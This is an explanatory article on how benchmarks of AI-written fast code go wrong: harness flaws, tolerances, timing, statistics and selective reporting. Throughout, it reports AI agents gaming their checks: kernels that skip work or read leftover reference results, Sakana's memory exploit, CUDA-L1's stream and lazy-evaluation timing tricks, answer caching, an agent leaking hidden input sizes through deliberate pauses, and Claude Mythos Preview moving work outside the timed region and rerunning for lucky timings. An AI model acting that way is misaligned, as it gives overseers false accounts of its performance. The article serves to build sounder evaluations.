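**Some code works only on the test inputs.** *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to find the first number in a list that exceeds a threshold. The agents could read the code that generated the inputs, which always put the only match between 40% and 70% of the way through the list. Twelve of 36 final answers searched that stretch first. They were right on every input the generator could produce and wrong whenever a match came earlier. The team then used a generator that also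 plants an earlier match, which led the harness to reject 33 of 84 answers.

Such a shortcut can be legitimate. If the instructions had specified that the match would be in the middle of the list, searching there first would have been a good optimization. Whoever sets the task therefore has to state which inputs the program must handle and test it across their whole range.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's notes on an updated version of the benchmark, lists several ways models skipped the assigned work. Some kernels did nothing and passed because the harness read the result from memory that still held the reference program's answer. A harness can prevent this by running the new kernel before the reference. Other models wrote a kernel but never called it, and left the calculation to PyTorch. The output is then correct, but the speedup doesn't measure the kernel's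 performance.

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) found exploits of this sort in about 10% of an earlier model's answers to single-operation tasks. That model's training had given no reward to code without a Triton kernel, but the check only required the kernel to appear in the text. *Dr. Kernel* instead records which kernels run, and rejects a program if none does. This still wouldn't catch the two faulty softmax kernels, which did run. A separate scan of the source code for forbidden library calls also missed them, because they made none.

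### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known public correction of such results came from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025 it presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels, test them and build on the fastest. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system's kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speedup on those 186 was 1.52×, and some operations reached 50× or more. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

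Outsiders tried to confirm the speedups and couldn't. Four days after the paper's date, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the technology site Hackster, quoted the company's admission that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologized, said it had made the harness more robust, and promised to revise the paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results put the gain closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, relaying a Nikkei Asia report. That corresponds to speedups of 1.1× to 2×. The published median was already in this range, so the correction mattered most for the extreme speedups that had drawn attention.

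Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues examined KernelBench itself in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). They ran a new version of the system on the benchmark's 200 tasks made up of single operations or short chains of operations, and got an average speedup of 3.13×. They then removed the tasks they considered contaminated, which were those whose outputs were all close to zero or hardly depended on the inputs, and those whose baseline a language model judged wasteful. The average fell to 1.49×.

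In one of the removed tasks, the program applies softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. A kernel that wrote in the 1 and skipped the rest of the calculation scored almost 124×. Its output is correct for every input of that shape, so comparing outputs could not have caught the problem, which was in the task itself. KernelBench v0.1 has since repaired tasks of this kind, for instance by moving the softmax to where it affects the result.

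For most of the removed tasks, however, the only fault listed is an inefficient baseline. One is the diagonal-matrix multiplication, where a kernel scored 51× by skipping the zeros. That kernel does the job, so the fall from 3.13× to 1.49× reflects weak baselines as well as faulty checks, and not all of it is due to cheating.

Lange and colleagues built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel on several shapes and starting values. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust a network. The best kernels were up to 2.5× as fast as PyTorch on the forward pass, with smaller gains on the backward pass. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage on shapes the system hadn't tuned them for, but a kernel for a larger network block kept its advantage.

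The system also has language models review each kernel before it runs on a GPU. After tuning, these reviewers were right about compilation errors in 82% of cases, memory errors in 80% and numerical errors in 73%. Lange and colleagues tuned each reviewer on only 30 kernels, so the percentages are rough. The reviewers can save GPU time by discarding bad kernels early, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests. The whole process, from writing a kernel to profiling it, cost about $5 in model fees and took less than two hours on four GPUs.

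Sakana's original kernels are still in circulation, and anyone who compares a new system with them has to check them again. For each of 59 tasks, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel in Sakana's archive. If that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the researchers moved on to the next fastest.

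### Secret inputs

An agent can't fit its program to test inputs that it can't see or predict. HPCAgent-Bench generates its test inputs from secret seeds (a seed is the number from which a random generator computes its sequence). The inputs vary in size and contents, and the contents come from three distributions. The final grade uses a different seed from the practice scores that an agent can request while it works, so tuning a program to the practice inputs gains nothing.

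Budanaz and colleagues tested what happens without this protection. On fixed inputs, one model's program for adding up a list achieved a 5309× speedup by storing its answer and returning it when the same input came back. The speedup fell to 20× on fresh inputs.

The harness must run the reference program on each fresh input, and someone has to check that the input is valid, since some calculations work only for certain kinds of matrix. The team took 494 tasks from existing benchmarks and repaired the inputs of 201. On some original inputs, large numbers canceled almost completely and left a tiny remainder that was largely rounding error, so no tolerance could separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

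### A tolerance that grows with the sum

Rounding errors accumulate, so a program that adds a million numbers deserves more tolerance than one that adds ten. HPCAgent-Bench uses the same formula as KernelBench for each number, but raises the absolute tolerance to at least

ε × √ℓ × M

ε is the relative size of a rounding step in the format used for the sum, about 0.00000012 for 32-bit numbers. In the second term, ℓ is the number of values added to produce one output, or 1 if the program adds nothing. M is the largest absolute value in the reference output, and makes the tolerance grow with the size of the answers.

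The rule uses the square root of ℓ because rounding errors go up about as often as down and partly cancel out. As in a random walk, 100 times as many errors typically produce a total only about 10 times as large. If every error went in the same direction, the total would grow in proportion to ℓ.

Suppose a program adds a million products for each output, and the outputs are around 250,000. The formula gives 0.00000012 × 1,000 × 250,000, or 30. The relative tolerance of 0.001 for 32-bit numbers allows another 250. The textbook multiplication that was off by 53.5 would pass with outputs of this size. For a sum of 100 products with outputs around 25, the formula gives only 0.00003.

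This rule alone doesn't solve the problem of zeros. HPCAgent-Bench's ordinary absolute tolerance for 32-bit numbers is 0.00001, which is still larger than every correct output in KernelBench's softmax task. A second check covers the output as a whole:

√(sum of squared errors) ≤ relative tolerance × √(sum of squared reference outputs)

If a kernel returns zeros, its errors are as large as the reference outputs, so the left side is 1,000 times the limit. If a kernel leaves out half of the softmax outputs, the left side would be about 700 times the limit. The second check also catches small errors that pass individually but add up across the output.

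If the sum is so long that rounding alone could use up the relative tolerance, the harness marks the case as ungradeable. For 32-bit numbers, this happens at about 70 million terms. The 16-bit formats use a separate rule that grows more slowly with the length of the sum.

To test the tolerances, Budanaz and colleagues corrupted correct outputs in 17 different ways. The number-by-number check accepted up to 2.1% of the corrupted outputs on tasks about loops and up to 7.0% on scientific code. Adding the second check lowered the maximum for scientific code to 3.2%. Correct programs produced less than 4% of the error that the second check allows, so a stricter limit might catch more corrupted outputs without rejecting correct programs.

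### Proofs and human review

A program can pass every test in a harness and still fail on other inputs. Formal verification avoids this by proving that the program meets a written specification for every permitted input, with software checking the proof. Martínez and Sorensen had Claude models write verified programs for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks, using Kuiper, a framework for verified GPU code. If the specification is right, such a proof rules out programs that omit part of the output or work only on the test data.

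Most of the proofs don't rule out numerical instability. Only 14 of the 100 guarantee the exact result, and these cover simple operations such as taking a maximum. The other 86 show that the program would be correct if computers didn't round, but they put no limit on the rounding error. Most of the verified kernels are also slower than they could be, which is a serious drawback when the aim is a speedup. A person had to direct the agents and review every solution. Early on, agents repeatedly submitted fake solutions that just called the PyTorch reference, and an agent can prove that a program meets a specification too weak to be useful. Newer models have probably reduced the effort, but somebody still has to read the specifications.

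Human review is useful in ordinary testing too. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel, even after all automated checks. The workload is manageable if software first picks out the suspicious cases. HPCAgent-Bench's automated checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions for people to examine, about one in 200. However, a filter that flags only impossible speeds would have passed the faulty softmax kernel that scored 1.741×. Reviewers should therefore also read the programs behind the headline result and a random sample of the others.

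The harness needs testing too. Agarwal and colleagues found ten errors in their own measurements, some of which made correct kernels look wrong. In one case, the reference network and the new one had received different random weights, so three correct kernels appeared to be off by 140%. Running a known-good kernel through the whole procedure exposed four of the ten errors. Running a kernel that returns zeros would be an equally easy way to check that the harness rejects incorrect kernels.

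### Training code

Training code has no single correct output. Two runs of the same program with different seeds produce different networks of similar quality, and a better learning method may produce a network very different from the baseline's. A faster program therefore counts as correct if its trained model reaches a set quality, and the speedup compares how long it and the baseline take to reach that quality.

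A loose quality test allows an agent to trade quality for speed. The model improves slowly near the end of training, so stopping a little early saves time and does little harm. Suppose a program needs 100 minutes to reach the target, and the last 5 minutes improve the model only slightly. A version that stops after 95 minutes has a speedup of 1.05× without any improvement to the code. If the slightly worse model passes the test, the harness will record this as progress.

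The NanoGPT speedrun requires an average loss of 3.28 or less on a fixed set of validation text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. One successful run isn't enough, because the loss varies by chance from run to run. Entrants have to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the program's true average loss meets the target.

For example, suppose a program's runs have an average of 3.281 and a standard deviation of 0.0013, so the program narrowly misses the target of 3.28. A single run then has a 22% chance of ending below the target. With five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 71%, and an entrant who showed only that run would appear to have met the target. Under the significance rule, four such runs would need an average of about 3.277, and sixteen would need about 3.279. Extra runs therefore let an honest entrant aim for an average closer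 to the target, but they use more computing time.

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark for AI hardware and software, measures the time until a model first reaches a target, such as 75.9% accuracy at classifying images. Chance directly affects this time, because one run may need more passes through the data than another. Entrants therefore submit several runs, usually three to ten depending on the task. The organizers drop the fastest and slowest and average the rest. If five runs take 50, 52, 53, 55 and 70 minutes, the result is 53.3 minutes. The fastest run alone would have given 50 minutes, and averaging all five would have given 56.

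MLPerf also limits what entrants may change. In its main division, entrants must all train the same model, and the organizers compare its learning speed with that of reference runs. The speedrun allows far more freedom, so it relies more on its loss target to check the model's quality. But a change that leaves the loss at 3.28 can still make the model worse at something the validation text hardly tests, such as keeping track of a very long document.

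## Timing the program

The simplest way to time a program is to read the clock, run the program and read the clock again. This can give a badly wrong result even if the clock is accurate, because the second reading may come before the work is done, or the program may reuse an answer from an earlier run. Small differences in time can also be due to chance, since the same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice. A careful timing procedure includes a step to guard against each of these errors.

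### What the clock covers

The timed region is whatever runs between the two clock readings. It should contain all the work the program must repeat for every new input. One-time preparation, such as compiling the code, can stay outside it if the baseline is timed the same way.

In Anthropic's training task, Claude Mythos Preview moved the computation out of the timed region and left only a lookup inside. If the computation takes 100 seconds and the lookup 0.1 seconds, the harness records a 1000× speedup, although anyone using the program would wait as long as before. Such a hack is detectable because the timed part takes the same time however much training the task requires, and the whole test takes far longer than the timed part. A harness that also records the total time makes the hack easy to spot.

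Anthropic probably caught the worst hacks by excluding flagged trials and reviewing the top scores by hand. But the headline figure for this task is an average over trials, so a milder hack that the automated check missed in a lower-scoring trial could still have raised it.

The measured speedup also depends on where the data is when timing starts. A GPU usually has its own memory, and copying data into it can take longer than the calculation. Budanaz and colleagues put the data in GPU memory before they start timing GPU programs in HPCAgent-Bench. This is fair for a kernel inside a larger GPU program, where the data is already in GPU memory, but it would overstate the speedup of a kernel whose data has to be copied from the CPU each time.

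### Warm-up runs

A program's first run is often much slower than later ones. Some systems compile code only when a program first calls it, and the processor's caches (small, fast memories for recently used data) don't yet hold the program's data. Suppose compiled PyTorch takes 20 seconds on its first call and 10 milliseconds on each later call. The average over ten calls is about 2 seconds, so a new kernel that also takes 10 milliseconds would appear 200 times faster. The error would be obvious from the individual times, because the first is 2,000 times as long as the others. Harnesses prevent it by running each program at least once before the timing starts.

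If the baseline always runs first, the new program benefits from a GPU that is already warm. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write fast GPU code. They ran both programs in every round, in random order, to cancel the warm-GPU advantage, but their results became a well-known case of faulty timing.

### Waiting for the GPU to finish

When a program uses a GPU, the CPU hands over the work and carries on. A harness that reads the clock at this point measures only the handover. If the handover takes 0.01 milliseconds and the kernel takes 5, the kernel looks 500 times faster than it is. The harness therefore has to synchronize, which means waiting for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock.

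KernelBench's harness timed only part of the work in some of CUDA-L1's programs. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams, at the same time. The harness put its start and end marks in the main stream, but these programs ran their work in extra streams, so the GPU could reach the end mark before that work finished. The harness did wait for all streams before it compared the outputs, so the answers were correct and only the times were wrong. Li and colleagues found this problem in 82 of the 250 programs. They now make the main stream wait for the others before the end mark.

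An earlier abstract, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face still shows on its page for *CUDA-L1*, gives an average speedup of 17.7× on KernelBench. The current version of the paper gives 3.12×, and the averages on other GPUs fell in a similar way:

| GPU | Earlier abstract | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (used in training) | 17.7× | 3.12× |
| L40 | 16.5× | 3.12× |
| RTX 3090 | 19.0× | 2.50× |
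| H100 | 17.8× | 2.39× |
| H20 | 13.9× | 2.37× |

The largest speedup on the A100 fell from 449× to 120×. If the other 168 programs already averaged 3.12× in the earlier version, the 82 faulty ones must have averaged about 48× to produce the earlier average. The median in the current version is 1.42×. This is consistent with the results of a commenter on the Hugging Face page, who had tested five of the programs and found speedups below 1.5×. However, the commenter had also removed PyTorch settings and features that the baseline lacked, so the timing error explains only part of that result.

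Li and colleagues describe another trick, which works even if the harness waits for every stream. The program returned an object that stored two matrices but didn't multiply them until something read the result. The correctness check was the first to read it, so the multiplication happened after the clock had stopped. Before stopping the clock, Li and colleagues now verify that the output is an ordinary array with its own memory.

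### Caches and repeated inputs

If a harness runs a program many times on the same data, that data may still be in the cache from the previous run. The commenter on Hugging Face also raised this objection against CUDA-L1. The effect can produce an impossibly high apparent memory speed. An H100 GPU can move at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from its main memory, so a kernel needs at least 9 microseconds to read 30 million bytes from there. If it takes 5, the kernel read some of the data from the cache or didn't read it at all.

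A harness can overwrite the cache between runs or rotate through more data than the cache can hold. Clearing the cache isn't always more realistic, because in a neural network the previous operation may have just left the data there. Whether or not the cache is cleared, both programs should start with it in the same state, and the report should describe that state.

Repeated inputs also allow a program to skip the computation and return a stored answer. In the HPCAgent-Bench case, the program recognized a repeated list by its memory address and a few of its numbers. Its speedup was 5309× on repeated inputs but only 20× on new ones, so repetition alone had multiplied the speedup by 265. In the individual times, this kind of caching should appear as one slow run followed by almost instant ones. A warm-up run hides this pattern because the harness discards the first run, which is the slow one.

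HPCAgent-Bench now switches between several sets of random inputs while it times a program. The harness also has to check the outputs of these timed runs. Some of CUDA-L1's programs stored results by memory address alone, so they returned an old answer when new numbers appeared at the same address. In a few cases, the wrong answer was close enough to pass the correctness check.

Timing can also leak information about hidden inputs. In practice runs, HPCAgent-Bench tests the agent's program on hidden inputs and reports only the speedup. One agent submitted programs that paused for a time calculated from the input's size, so it could work out the size from the reported speedup. The final grade used different inputs, and the agent's last program scored only about 1×. Budanaz and colleagues' harness flags code that pauses or reads a timer.

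### How often to run and which time to keep

Speedups are hard to measure on very short tasks because starting a kernel takes a fixed amount of time. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench tasks that took only microseconds on an H100. One, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 13 microseconds. If 10 of those went to starting the kernel, a kernel that did the calculation three times as fast would take 11 microseconds, a speedup of only 1.18×. The lab resized the tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The 13-microsecond task now takes 6.97 milliseconds, and with the same startup time, the same improvement would give a speedup of 2.99×.

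Repeated runs are necessary because other processes, the operating system and the state of the hardware all affect the time. Suppose five runs take 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2 and 19.6 seconds. Someone who ran the program only once would have a one in five chance of getting 19.6. The average is 12.0 seconds, while the median is 10.1 and would stay the same if the slowest run had taken a minute. The fastest time isn't affected by slow outliers either, but it tends to fall as the number of runs rises, so it favors whoever runs a program most often, as Mythos Preview did with its 160 extra experiments. Reports should give the spread beside the median, since a 3% speedup from a handful of runs means little if the times vary by 10%.

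During training, Li and colleagues gave each program its own GPU and measured it for 30 minutes, long enough for tens of thousands of rounds or more. They divided the measured speedups into seven groups, discarded the result if the group averages differed too much, and otherwise took the median of the seven averages. False large speedups still occurred occasionally, so when a speedup exceeded 3× or was more than twice the previous best, they repeated the measurement on another GPU of the same type and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%.

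Liu and colleagues also run only one program at a time on each GPU. When they train a model, they count any speedup above 3× as 3×, so that a rare timing error can't produce a huge reward. This cap makes sense in training, but in a published result it would hide real speedups above 3×.

### Testing whether the difference exceeds the noise

A significance test estimates how easily chance could have produced the measured difference. A common choice for running times is the one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the times. Suppose two programs each run four times:

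| Program | Times in seconds | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1, 10.3, 10.4, 10.6 | 10.35 |
| New program | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 | 9.95 |

The speedup is 10.35 ÷ 9.95, or 1.04×. One way to test it is to compare each of the new program's times with each of the baseline's. The new program is faster in 15 of the 16 pairs, and the only exception is 10.2 against 10.1. If the programs are equally fast, all 70 ways to divide the eight times into two groups of four are equally likely. The new program is faster in at least 15 pairs in only two of them, so the p-value, the probability of such a result by chance, is 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.03. The test is one-sided because it counts only results that favor the new program.

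If the new program's times are instead 9.8, 9.9, 10.2 and 10.5, its speedup is still 1.03×, but it wins only 12 pairs. Twelve of the 70 divisions give at least that many wins, so the p-value rises to 0.17. HPCAgent-Bench would record this speedup as 1× because it requires a p-value below 0.1.

The test suits running times because they rarely follow a bell curve. Replacing the baseline's 10.6 with 60 wouldn't change the p-value. But very small samples limit what the test can show. With three runs per program, there are only 20 ways to split the six times into two groups of three, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05 even if every run of the new program is faster than every baseline run.

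A threshold of 0.1 is lenient. Budanaz and colleagues test in whichever direction the medians point and count slowdowns as well as speedups. Two equally fast programs therefore have up to a 10% chance of counting as a speedup and the same chance of counting as a slowdown. Over many tasks these errors partly cancel out, but a single headline speedup needs a stricter threshold. The test changed only 215 of 8,764 correct results to 1×, so most differences on this benchmark were well above the noise.

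Statistical significance also doesn't measure how large a speedup is. With enough runs, a program that is reliably 0.1% faster will pass a significance test, so a report should give the speedup as well as the p-value.

### Re-timing four benchmarks

Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, examined four benchmarks of small Python tasks. Each task comes with a standard solution and a second one that the benchmark presents as faster. The researchers ran each solution 30 times on the benchmark's own inputs and compared the run times with the Mann–Whitney test. The second solution was significantly faster (p < 0.05) on only 94 of 1,538 tasks (6.11%).

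| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per program in the original benchmark | Tasks with a significant speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 1 | 56 (5.6%) |
| Mercury | 256 | 1 | 11 (4.3%) |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 5 | 16 (13.6%) |
| Enamel | 164 | 6 | 11 (6.7%) |

Budanaz and colleagues cite the 6.11% as evidence that reported speedups are often unreliable. The percentage was low mainly because of the solutions and test inputs, not noise. Le and colleagues examined 308 of the other 1,444 tasks by hand. On 99 of them, the second solution was identical to the first or contained no change that should affect its speed. On the remaining 209, it used a method that should be faster, but the test inputs didn't show the advantage. Noise explains some of the false labels too. One of Mercury's "faster" solutions only reorders a few conditions, and over 30 runs the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

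For example, one Enamel task is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution tries every combination of three, while the faster one goes through only pairs. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, so the standard solution checks at most 20 combinations and the faster one at most 14. With 1,000 numbers, the standard solution would check up to 166 million and the faster one up to half a million.

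Le and colleagues then had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 tasks that had shown no significant speedup. Tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1 revealed a significant speedup on 24% of these tasks, and tests written by GPT-4o did so on 25%. Most of the supposedly faster solutions still had no demonstrated speedup. Some may have been slower, because a one-sided statistical test doesn't distinguish slower programs from equally fast ones. Le and colleagues also counted failures and timeouts as not significant.

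The 94 positive results are more reliable. On 92 of them, the second solution was faster in at least 74% of all pairs of runs, which chance alone would produce in about one comparison in a thousand. But the average improvement on these tasks was modest, between 6.6% and 27.1% depending on the benchmark.

### Bias that repetition can't remove

Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of noise, which makes some runs faster and others slower, but not the effect of bias, which pushes every run in the same direction. *Producing wrong data without doing anything obviously wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) showed that seemingly irrelevant details of a setup can cause enough bias to reverse a conclusion. One such detail is link order, the order in which the linker joins the compiled parts of a program. Changing it doesn't affect what the program calculates, but it moves the parts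 to different places in memory, which can affect how well the processor's caches work.

Suppose a new program is really 2% faster than the baseline, but an unlucky memory layout makes it take 4% longer. Its measured speedup is 1.02 ÷ 1.04, or 0.98×. Repeating the test a thousand times with the same layout would reduce random noise but not this bias. Mytkowicz and colleagues found such bias on all three processor designs and both compilers they tried, and in most of the C programs in a standard benchmark collection. They also surveyed 133 recent papers, and none of those with experimental results dealt with the problem adequately.

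Researchers can use two methods to check whether a speedup comes from the code change itself or from incidental details of the setup. They can randomize the setup, for instance by building each program with many different link orders and comparing the results across all of them. They can also change a suspected detail on purpose and see whether the speedup changes with it. These checks matter for agents that keep the fastest of hundreds of versions, because a small edit can change the memory layout as well as the code, and the winning version may be faster partly because of its layout.

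The machine can bias results, as Anthropic found when its training task ran on different types of processor. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GSO, SWE-Perf and a similar benchmark, SWE-fficiency. It reran the reference improvements, which are supposed to make each project faster, three times on each of four types of cloud machine. On SWE-Perf, most running times hardly changed. According to Budanaz and colleagues, the reference improvements held up in all 12 reruns on only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks and 11 of SWE-Perf's 140. This is a strict standard, but an agent's speedup is hard to interpret if even the reference solution doesn't reliably produce one.

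### Speeds that the hardware can't reach

The roofline bound, the least time the hardware needs for a computation, offers a last check on the timing. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works out the bound for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in a 16-bit format on an H100. The multiplication takes about 137 billion calculations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the calculations need at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data needs only 0.029 milliseconds, so the calculations set the bound. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, any reported speedup above 1.45× must be an error or a hack. Even a time very close to the bound is suspicious, because real kernels don't use the hardware perfectly.

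HPCAgent-Bench automatically applies a similar test, flagging any result that would have required moving the program's data at more than twice the memory's peak speed. On the test machine, a program that has to move a billion bytes is flagged if it finishes in under 94 microseconds. Budanaz and colleagues also flag speedups above 2000× for CPU programs and 16,000× for GPU programs, and leave flagged results out of the score. A further check caught two programs in CPU tests that had run their calculations on the GPU. Their times were possible for the machine, but the speedups would have been credited to the CPU.

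Limits this loose catch only extreme cases. The 5309× program would have exceeded the CPU limit, but when a timing error turns a true 1.1× speedup into 3×, the measured speed is usually still below the hardware limit, so only the earlier steps can prevent the error.

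## Choosing which runs, settings and tasks to report

Even with a fair baseline, correct output and careful timing, a published speedup is usually one result out of many. The agent writes several programs, the benchmark has many tasks, and researchers time each program repeatedly and try several setups. If they keep only the best result at each of these levels, the exaggerations multiply.

Suppose an agent's programs are typically no faster than the baseline. A lucky timing might raise the reported speedup by 5%, picking the best of eight attempts might double it, a favorable GPU might add 30%, and leaving out the weaker tasks might add 50%. Together these give 1.05 × 2 × 1.3 × 1.5, or about 4.1×, even though every measurement is genuine. Some of these choices can be legitimate. Users can also run the agent eight times and keep the fastest program, for example, but they can't reliably reproduce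 a lucky timing.

### The arithmetic of the best attempt

The best attempt exceeds a typical one by more when there are more attempts or when their results vary more widely. Because speedups multiply, their variation is easiest to describe on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the natural logarithm of an agent's speedup follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The median speedup is then 1×, and about two-thirds of attempts fall between 0.61× and 1.65×.

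The chance that eight independent attempts all stay below a given speedup is the chance for one attempt, raised to the eighth power. It equals 50% when the chance for one attempt is 91.7%. On a bell curve, 91.7% of values lie below the point 1.385 standard deviations above the center, so

typical best of 8 = e^(0.5 × 1.385) = 2.0×

For 20 attempts the point lies 1.824 standard deviations above the center, and the typical best is 2.5×. The same calculation gives the other values in this table, all for an agent whose median speedup is 1×:

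| Attempts | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 8 | 1.15× | 2.0× | 4.0× |
| 20 | 1.20× | 2.5× | 6.2× |
| 30 | 1.22× | 2.7× | 7.4× |
| 300 | 1.33× | 4.1× | 17× |

Reporting only the best attempt favors erratic agents. On a single attempt, an agent with a median speedup of 1.5× and a standard deviation of 0.1 would usually beat one with a median of 1× and a standard deviation of 0.5. But if each has eight attempts and only the best counts, the first typically reaches 1.7× and the second 2.0×.

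### Lucky timings and faster programs

Claude Mythos Preview got a "NEW BEST" of 7.473 microseconds by rerunning a program it had not changed, an example of selecting a lucky timing. Anthropic quotes the model's notes, which describe this as "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". In its reasoning, the model planned to "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low."

The record was about two standard deviations below the stable median of about 7.58 microseconds. If the noise follows a bell curve, 2.3% of runs are at least that fast, and 100 runs have a 90% chance of including at least one. A reading like this was therefore to be expected in the model's 160 or so extra experiments.

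Choosing the fastest of several different programs is legitimate, but the timing used to choose it is biased low. Suppose an agent writes 100 versions that all really take 10 seconds, and the timing noise has a standard deviation of 2%. The fastest reading will typically be about 9.5 seconds, which looks like a 1.05× speedup, but a fresh timing of that version will be about 10 seconds. If one version really takes 8 seconds, a fresh timing of it will still be about 8 seconds.

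HPCAgent-Bench times programs separately for practice scores and for the final grade. In the experiments of Budanaz and colleagues, practice scores used the fastest of five runs on one input, while the final grade used the medians of new runs. An agent could therefore choose a program because of a lucky practice score, but that luck didn't carry over into the published speedup.

The cost must include every attempt, including those that fail. If one attempt costs $3 and the published program is the best of 20, that program cost $60. Budanaz and colleagues, for example, count the tokens an agent uses on unsolved tasks when they compare costs.

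### Best and average in Anthropic's kernel task

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview lists a training speedup of 51.91× and a kernel speedup of 399.42× in the same table. According to the labels, the training figure is the average of the best version from each trial, while the kernel figure is the best result from any trial.

| Model | Best kernel speedup, standard scaffold | Best kernel speedup, experimental scaffold |
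|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252.42× | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399.42× | – |

With the standard scaffold, Mythos Preview's best speedup was 399.42×, 2.1 times Opus 4.6's 190×. But the experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's best speedup by a factor of 2.2, to 427×, ahead of Mythos Preview. Comparing 427× with 399.42× would make the newer model look worse, and comparing 190× with 427× without mentioning the scaffold would make the gain look like the result of a much better model. The experimental scaffold also moved Opus 4.6 from just below the speedup that Anthropic equates with 8 hours of expert work to well above the speedup it equates with 40 hours.

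Opus 4.6 also looks worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, when they are compared by best result (190× against 252.42×). This could be a real decline or one unusually good trial of Opus 4.5. Anthropic writes in the Opus 4.6 card that the model performed "substantially higher" than earlier ones on this task, and shows histograms of results with the standard scaffold. Histograms are more informative than a maximum because a single trial barely changes them. Anthropic also reports a mean above 100× for Opus 4.6, so its best trial was less than 1.9 times its average.

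Anthropic ran 30 trials of each evaluation for that card and reported the maximum score for most of them. It argued that faults in its test software were therefore unlikely to affect the overall picture. That is true of faults that make a trial fail, since the maximum leaves out failed trials. But a fault that inflates the score of a single trial can make that score the reported result. In two parts of a kernel evaluation, Opus 4.6 consistently submitted solutions that the instructions prohibited. Checking the top-scoring trials by hand, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, is therefore essential when the maximum is reported.

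The best result across trials suits a rule-out evaluation, where even one trial above the threshold matters. It is a poor guide to what a user can expect from one run, and the median or average is better for that. A report that gives the median, the best result and the number of trials serves both purposes.

### Differences between identical runs

Budanaz and colleagues measured how much an agent's results vary when nothing about the setup changes. They chose four kernels and ran each of two models 20 times on every kernel. The largest range was on kmp, a text-search task. Programs by one model, Qwen3.8-27B, ranged from 0.51× to almost 100×, with a median of 9.65×. Timing noise can't explain this, because the runs used different algorithms:

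| Final program on kmp | Runs | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook search algorithm | 5 | 0.90× |
| Search without conditional branches | 3 | 4.17× |
| Lookup of several symbols at once | 4 | 10.6× |
| Bit-packed data and vector instructions | 3 | 11.1× |
| Lookup of several symbols, on several threads | 4 | 79.4× |
| Bit-packed data and vector instructions, on several threads | 1 | 97.8× |

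Depending on which run was chosen, a report of a single run could have shown the agent making text search 98 times faster or making it slower. The bell-curve formula is only a rough guide to such data. With this kernel's standard deviation of 1.73, it predicts that the best of 20 runs would have more than 20 times the median speedup, but the actual figure was about 10 times. The results cluster around a few algorithms, and the speed of the best one is limited.

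Reducing a model's randomness does not reliably narrow the range of speedups. At a temperature of 0 (a setting that makes a model choose the most likely next word), Qwen's range on kmp narrowed to 1.8–11×, but the range for the other model, OSS-120B, widened from 0.85–11× to 1–70×. Variation was much smaller on gelu, a neural-network operation, where Qwen's correct programs ranged from 1.07× to 1.45× at the default temperature. Budanaz and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which already ran in parallel and left agents with only minor tuning to do.

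This variation limits what a benchmark can detect. If two setups each run once on the same n kernels, the smallest difference that a test at the 5% level will find 80% of the time is

smallest detectable ratio = e^(2.8 × √2 × standard deviation ÷ √n)

For 40 kernels, this gives 1.3× for OSS-120B (standard deviation 0.41) and 2.0× for Qwen (standard deviation 1.09). A team would need roughly 2,000 kernels to detect a 10% difference between two versions of Qwen's setup. A 10% gap between two agents in a ranking based on one run per task is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

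### Scaffold, budget and too little effort

A low speedup can be as misleading as a high one if nobody tried hard to get a good result. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving its prompts, giving it tools or allowing more attempts. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) is an early example of how much elicitation can matter, and its comparison is still instructive even though the models are long out of date.

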